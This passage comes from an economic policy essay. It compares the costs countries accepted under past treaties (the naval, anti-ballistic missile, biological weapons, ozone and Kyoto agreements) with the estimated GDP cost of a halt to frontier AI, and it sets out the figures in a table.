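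All three navies gave up less than they had expected. Aircraft carriers made battleships much less important in the Second World War, and the treaty had allowed the United States and Japan to finish some of their cancelled ships as carriers. States also kept competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan's view of the bargain changed, and at the end of 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

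The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and a 1974 amendment cut that to one. Neither side gave up much that worked, because an attacker could overwhelm such defences by adding warheads, usually at lower cost. The United States spent roughly $6 billion on its programme, about 0.35% of a year's GDP in the mid-1970s. The House of Representatives voted to close the one American site in October 1975, a day after it became fully operational, so Congress evidently placed little value even on the defence that the treaty still allowed.

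Thirty years later, the US government saw the same treaty as a serious sacrifice because it wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. It left the treaty in 2002. Governments could change their minds about an AI agreement in the same way, especially if each year of restraint made the forgone systems look more valuable.

The United States also lost little by giving up germ weapons. When President Nixon renounced them in 1969, his advisers regarded them as slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer states could have learned from American research how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no system of inspections.

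The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its leaders either valued the weapons much more than the Americans did or didn't believe that the Americans had stopped. Even an accurate estimate of what the United States gave up under the ban would not have revealed either motive.

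Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets. Battleships and missile-defence radars were unusually easy to verify because each side could count them from outside. A secret training run is more like a germ laboratory, which is hard to identify from outside, although the chips it needs are easier to find than a flask of bacteria.

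### The figures side by side

These are approximate shares of American GDP, except for the Stern and IPCC figures, which are shares of world GDP:

| Agreement and estimate | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Complete CFC phase-out, 1992 forecast | $2.0 billion a year | 0.03% a year |
| CFC phase-out, think tank's forecast for cooling alone | $4.5–9.9 billion a year | 0.06–0.14% a year |
| Kyoto, early government forecast | $7–11 billion a year | 0.1% a year |
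| Kyoto, industry-funded forecast | $300 billion a year | 3.3% a year |
| Kyoto, Nordhaus and Boyer | $325 billion in total | 5.5%, once |
| Deep climate cuts, Stern | – | 1% a year by 2050 |
| Limiting warming to 2°C, IPCC | – | 1.3–2.7% in 2050 |
| Limiting warming to 1.5°C, IPCC | – | 2.6–4.2% in 2050 |
| 1922 naval treaty, money already spent on unfinished ships | $330 million in total | 0.45%, once |
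| 1972 missile defence treaty, cost of the American programme | $6 billion in total | 0.35%, once |
| Halt to frontier AI, worked example | $0.13–8.7 trillion in 2030 | 0.4–26% in 2030 |

The biological weapons ban has no row because money is a poor measure of what either side gave up. The two weapons rows show money already spent, which the countries could not recover whether or not they signed. Both treaties saved money afterwards. Nordhaus and Boyer's total for Kyoto looks large because it covers many years. At an interest rate of 5%, it is equivalent to about $16 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP.

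Even the smallest estimated loss from an AI halt is about 13 times the yearly cost of the CFC phase-out. The middle estimate, 4.2%, equals the top of the IPCC's range for the cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a binding one that cost this much. Governments have accepted losses of that size in an emergency. Jones estimates that the United States gave up 4% of GDP during the pandemic.

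The low figures at the top of the table partly reflect which treaties governments choose to sign. A state that expects an agreement to be expensive usually refuses to sign it or weakens it before signing, so cheap agreements are over-represented in any list of successes.

### Where the comparison fails

The ozone figures are abatement costs, the costs of cutting a harmful activity. A factory that replaced CFCs had to buy new equipment with money it already had. Most of the cost of an AI halt would be income that nobody had yet received. People tend to resent a new bill more than a pay rise that never comes, so a government might find 1% of GDP in forgone gains easier to defend than 1% in higher prices. Investors and construction workers who had counted on the AI boom would still feel it as an ordinary loss. The climate figures fall in between, because the IPCC also compares two future paths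 of GDP, but much of the gap comes from spending on equipment.

Forecasters also knew far more about the older industries than they do about AI. EPA could list the uses of CFCs, but nobody can list the products that a halt to AI would prevent, because they don't exist yet. The National Academies assumed that the main CFC substitutes would cost two to three times as much as the originals. EPA's forecasts were uncertain by a factor of nearly three, compared with about 65 in the worked example for AI. Forecasts for Kyoto still differed by a factor of up to 39, even though economists had studied energy for decades.

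Naval officers likewise thought they knew what a battleship could do. The 1922 treaty restricted this familiar weapon but left room for the aircraft carrier, which was less well understood and turned out to matter more. A cap on frontier training would instead let states keep the AI systems they understood while giving up those whose uses they could only guess at.

The costs also differ in timing. EPA expected the yearly cost of CFC controls to level off eventually, whereas the loss from an AI halt would keep growing. But a halt might only delay the gains from AI, while the CFC controls were permanent. In the worked example's most expensive case, American GDP in 2030 would be $35.7 trillion instead of $44.4 trillion. If the halt ended then and the economy immediately grew at the 15% a year that the scenario assumes, GDP would reach $44.4 trillion about a year and a half late.
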